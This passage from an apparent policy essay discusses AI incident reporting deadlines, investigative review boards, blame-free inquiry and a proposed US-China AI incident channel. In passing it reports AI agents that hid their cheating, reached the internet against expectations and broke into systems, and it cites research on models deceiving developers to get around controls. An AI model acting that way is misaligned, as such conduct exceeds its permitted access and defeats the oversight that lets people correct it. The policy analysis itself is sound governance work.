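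| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | A reasonable belief, or a determination, that an incident occurred (see below) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Ortega's proposal (2025) | 24 hours | An event that weakens the company's own safety case | Not law |

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to HSF Kramer, the Commission can already enforce that duty. In Europe, the binding duty therefore falls mainly on developers of large models. Of the two state laws, only California's is in force today.

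"Reasonable likelihood" is a sensible standard because it lets a company report before it has proof. But the AI Act doesn't turn the phrase into a number, so a company that sees a 30 per cent chance that its agent stopped the pumps could argue that this does or doesn't meet the standard. It might also avoid the two-day deadline by arguing that the disruption wasn't irreversible, since engineers expected to restart the pumps by evening. But nobody can be sure on the first morning whether an outage will be reversible.

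Small changes in wording can move a reporting deadline by weeks. Under the RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, the 72-hour deadline ran from when a developer learned facts that supported a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. When the governor signed a revised version in December, her office described the deadline as 72 hours from determining that an incident had occurred. A cautious company might reach a reasonable belief on Monday but not make a determination until its lawyers finished their review the following month.

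#### What the deadlines would have changed

None of the existing deadlines would have sped up the identification of OpenAI's agents. They start running only when a company knows, or at least suspects, that its own model was involved, which took OpenAI nine days. It then gave notice well within every deadline in the table. A reporting duty helps when a company would prefer to keep quiet about what it knows, but does very little if the company hasn't noticed its model's involvement.

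Most of the rules also apply only after harm has occurred. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) finds that this creates a blind spot, because a developer may see its model do something dangerous but never see the harm that follows on other people's systems. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The only trigger the paper finds to work without confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The July agents did hide their cheating, but a lawyer could dispute whether this showed the materially higher risk of catastrophe that the Act also requires.

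In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that companies write a "national security case" before releasing a model, which is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. The case might claim that the model can't help a programmer with no security training find and exploit flaws in realistic systems. Any event that weakens such a claim would count as an incident, whether or not it hurt anyone, and the company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

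If OpenAI had written a claim that its test agents couldn't reach the internet, it would have had something to report in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. But Ortega's scheme covers only publicly released systems, so it would have excluded most of the July agents. He acknowledges in a footnote that companies could also write such cases for internal use. After 2026, these internal cases seem more urgent than those for public systems.

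#### Early and wrong, or late and right?

A low reporting standard produces many false alarms. American banks must report transactions on suspicion alone, and they filed about 4.6 million reports in 2023. An AI company that is fined for failing to report, but not for false alarms, will also report too much.

Suppose a 24-hour rule based on suspicion produces 200 reports a month, of which 10 concern real incidents, while a 15-day rule based on likely causation produces 12, of which 9 are real (the numbers are invented). Investigators often need to match a provider's report with a victim's, and a computer can do that if each report lists network addresses, file fingerprints and tokens. Most of the 190 false alarms would then match nothing and take up very little of anyone's time, although an official reading reports one at a time would much prefer the 15-day rule. Under the 24-hour rule, investigators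 could also find a match on the second day, when the victim may still have the logs.

Early reports are useful for finding connections but are poor grounds for naming anyone. A law could require both an early report and a later one, as NIS2 does with its staged reporting. The first would be confidential, would state how certain the company was, and wouldn't count as an admission. The later report would give the cause and correct any errors in the first. Egan and Nie add that companies need stable legal protection to share such information. This is plausible, but the protection shouldn't cover any carelessness that contributed to the incident.

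A two-stage reporting duty would help most in establishing whether AI was involved and whose system it was. It would do less to show whether anyone instructed the harm, because a company that ordered an attack isn't going to report it.

### Who investigates?

Investigators need to be able to get evidence from people who don't volunteer it. In 2016 Australia's first largely online census crashed within hours, and people speculated about a foreign state. Egan and Nie recount that, after months of work, investigators blamed poor preparation, which had left the site open to an amateurish attack. An outside inquiry had to establish this because each organisation involved had a reputation to protect.

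The United States had a body for such inquiries from 2022 to early 2025, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in which officials and private experts studied major incidents together. Its best-known report, from 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had entered Microsoft's cloud and read US officials' email. It found "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors", and Microsoft said it would adopt the board's recommendations. As an outside investigator, the board was also able to establish that Microsoft had published a probable cause, later realised it was wrong, and left it uncorrected for months.

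The same report shows how much detecting and investigating an intrusion depends on records. The State Department spotted the intrusion because it paid for more detailed logs than Microsoft's standard service included. The board never found out how the hackers obtained the stolen key that let them in, because the evidence no longer existed or nobody could find it.

The board couldn't compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. Its members served part-time, and it had few resources. It never reviewed the SolarWinds hack, which President Biden had ordered it to review first. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were studying a Chinese intrusion into American phone companies.

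Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board, which Egan and Nie say the American board helped to inspire, has somewhat stronger powers. The law that created it allows it to require an organisation to produce documents after first asking it to provide information voluntarily. Its reports may not apportion blame or determine liability. The board reviews incidents after the immediate response has ended, so it is designed to prevent future incidents and won't help a minister in the first hours of a current one.

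Egan and Nie propose an AI Security Review Board for the United States, with full-time expert members, its own funding and the power to issue subpoenas. Ortega's agency would also have the right to test the model itself and, to some extent, inspect its internal workings. Investigators could then replay an incident many times, with and without a particular instruction. Of all the remedies here, this would help most in determining whether the harm would have happened anyway. METR couldn't do this in July because OpenAI had locked the main model away.

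A subpoena would mainly be useful against a large domestic company that holds the records and would rather choose which ones to release. It wouldn't reach a Chinese developer or an anonymous person with a laptop, and it would be slower than voluntary cooperation from a provider.

The American government has so far relied on a voluntary arrangement. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the six companies that signed a White House accord agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They will also announce controls to stop models from entering systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor who already knows a company's systems could start work within hours of an incident. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor's position is closer to METR's in July than to that of an independent board.

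#### Blame and candour

International rules make prevention the sole purpose of aviation investigations and exclude blame and liability. Investigators publish a preliminary report within about 30 days and also examine serious near misses. The rules exclude blame on the reasoning that an engineer who approved a bad setting will say so only if the admission won't end up in court. AI incidents seem well suited to this approach because logs may not show whether an engineer read an agent's plan before clicking "approve", and the engineer may be the only person who knows.

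Prosecutors and courts ask who broke the law, which gives anyone who might lose a reason to say as little as possible. But under a system without any fault-finding, careless companies would escape blame, and victims would object. Egan and Nie want their board to create accountability, and praise the earlier board for embarrassing Microsoft into making improvements. Companies will be less candid with a board that embarrasses them, which is partly why it would need subpoena power.

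Investigators may not know at first whether a crime occurred. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, the National Transportation Safety Board looked for a mechanical cause while the FBI looked for a bomb or missile. After 16 months, the FBI concluded that it had found no evidence of a crime. In its final report, four years after the crash, the safety board concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in a tank. The two agencies quarrelled over evidence, but between them they tested both explanations properly.

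Something similar could work for an unexplained outage. The safety and criminal inquiries would use the same logs, and only what people told the safety investigators would stay out of court. If the logs showed that a person had ordered an attack, the police could take over without starting again.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". (SI, or super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints this alongside China's version, which uses "AI incidents" instead, and neither sentence defines an incident.

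Progress since then has been slow, at least in public. On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the two countries as establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent's main AI news the next day was that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working.

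There is a strong case for an AI incident channel between the US and China. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests a government might use it when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Suppose an American company loses track of an agent, and the agent enters a Chinese hospital's network. China sees an intrusion from American servers and suspects the US military. If Washington sends the agent's network addresses and a way to recognise its files, Chinese engineers can check them against their own logs, block the agent and see that it behaved the same way elsewhere. That could establish whose agent it was, and would be some evidence that nobody ordered the attack.

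The message would have to contain something China could check, because a bare denial is weak evidence. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 60 per cent chance that the US government ordered the intrusion and a 40 per cent chance that it was an accident. An innocent government would certainly deny ordering it, and a guilty one would do so perhaps 95 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a denial would lower the probability of guilt only from 60 to about 59 per cent.

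An unprompted warning with usable technical details is much stronger evidence of innocence. If an innocent government would send one 40 per cent of the time and a guilty government 5 per cent of the time, receiving one lowers the probability of guilt to 16 per cent. A guilty government could still exploit this by warning its rival after the operation had achieved its aim, so the timing of the warning matters.

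On the same invented numbers, if a working channel exists and no warning arrives, the probability of guilt rises from 60 to 70 per cent. But the silent government may not know about the agent, as Washington could hardly have known in July before OpenAI did. Triolo says both countries would first need to make their AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Without these steps, the channel could make an honest government look more guilty.

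Governments may also be reluctant to warn each other honestly, because a warning reveals what a country's systems can do and where they failed, and it invites claims for damages. Under the Shenzhen agreement, a government whose military agent had acted alone might also have to admit that it had broken its promise about human involvement. There is also little trust between the United States and China. In September, weeks before the channel was announced, US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and China rejected the claim (The Washington Times (2026)).

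Earlier hotlines have a discouraging record. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that American calls went unanswered after the US bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999 and after two aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the existing defence line require 48 hours' notice, and such lines lack technical experts. David Sedney, who negotiated the military system for the United States, told Fortune (2023) that Chinese officials answered test calls and holiday greetings but were very reluctant to use the line for anything substantive.

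A message can also reach a government without reaching the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the notice never reached the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile. Officials brought President Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase before they realised the mistake. In an AI incident, the person who needs the message might be a hospital's network engineer. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support without capable agencies produces "a channel rather than a process".

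Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend setting up regular, narrowly focused meetings before a crisis. The two governments could start by exchanging details of minor incidents every month. This would test whether messages reach the right engineers. It would also let each side check the other's warnings when little is at stake, which would help it decide whether to believe later ones.
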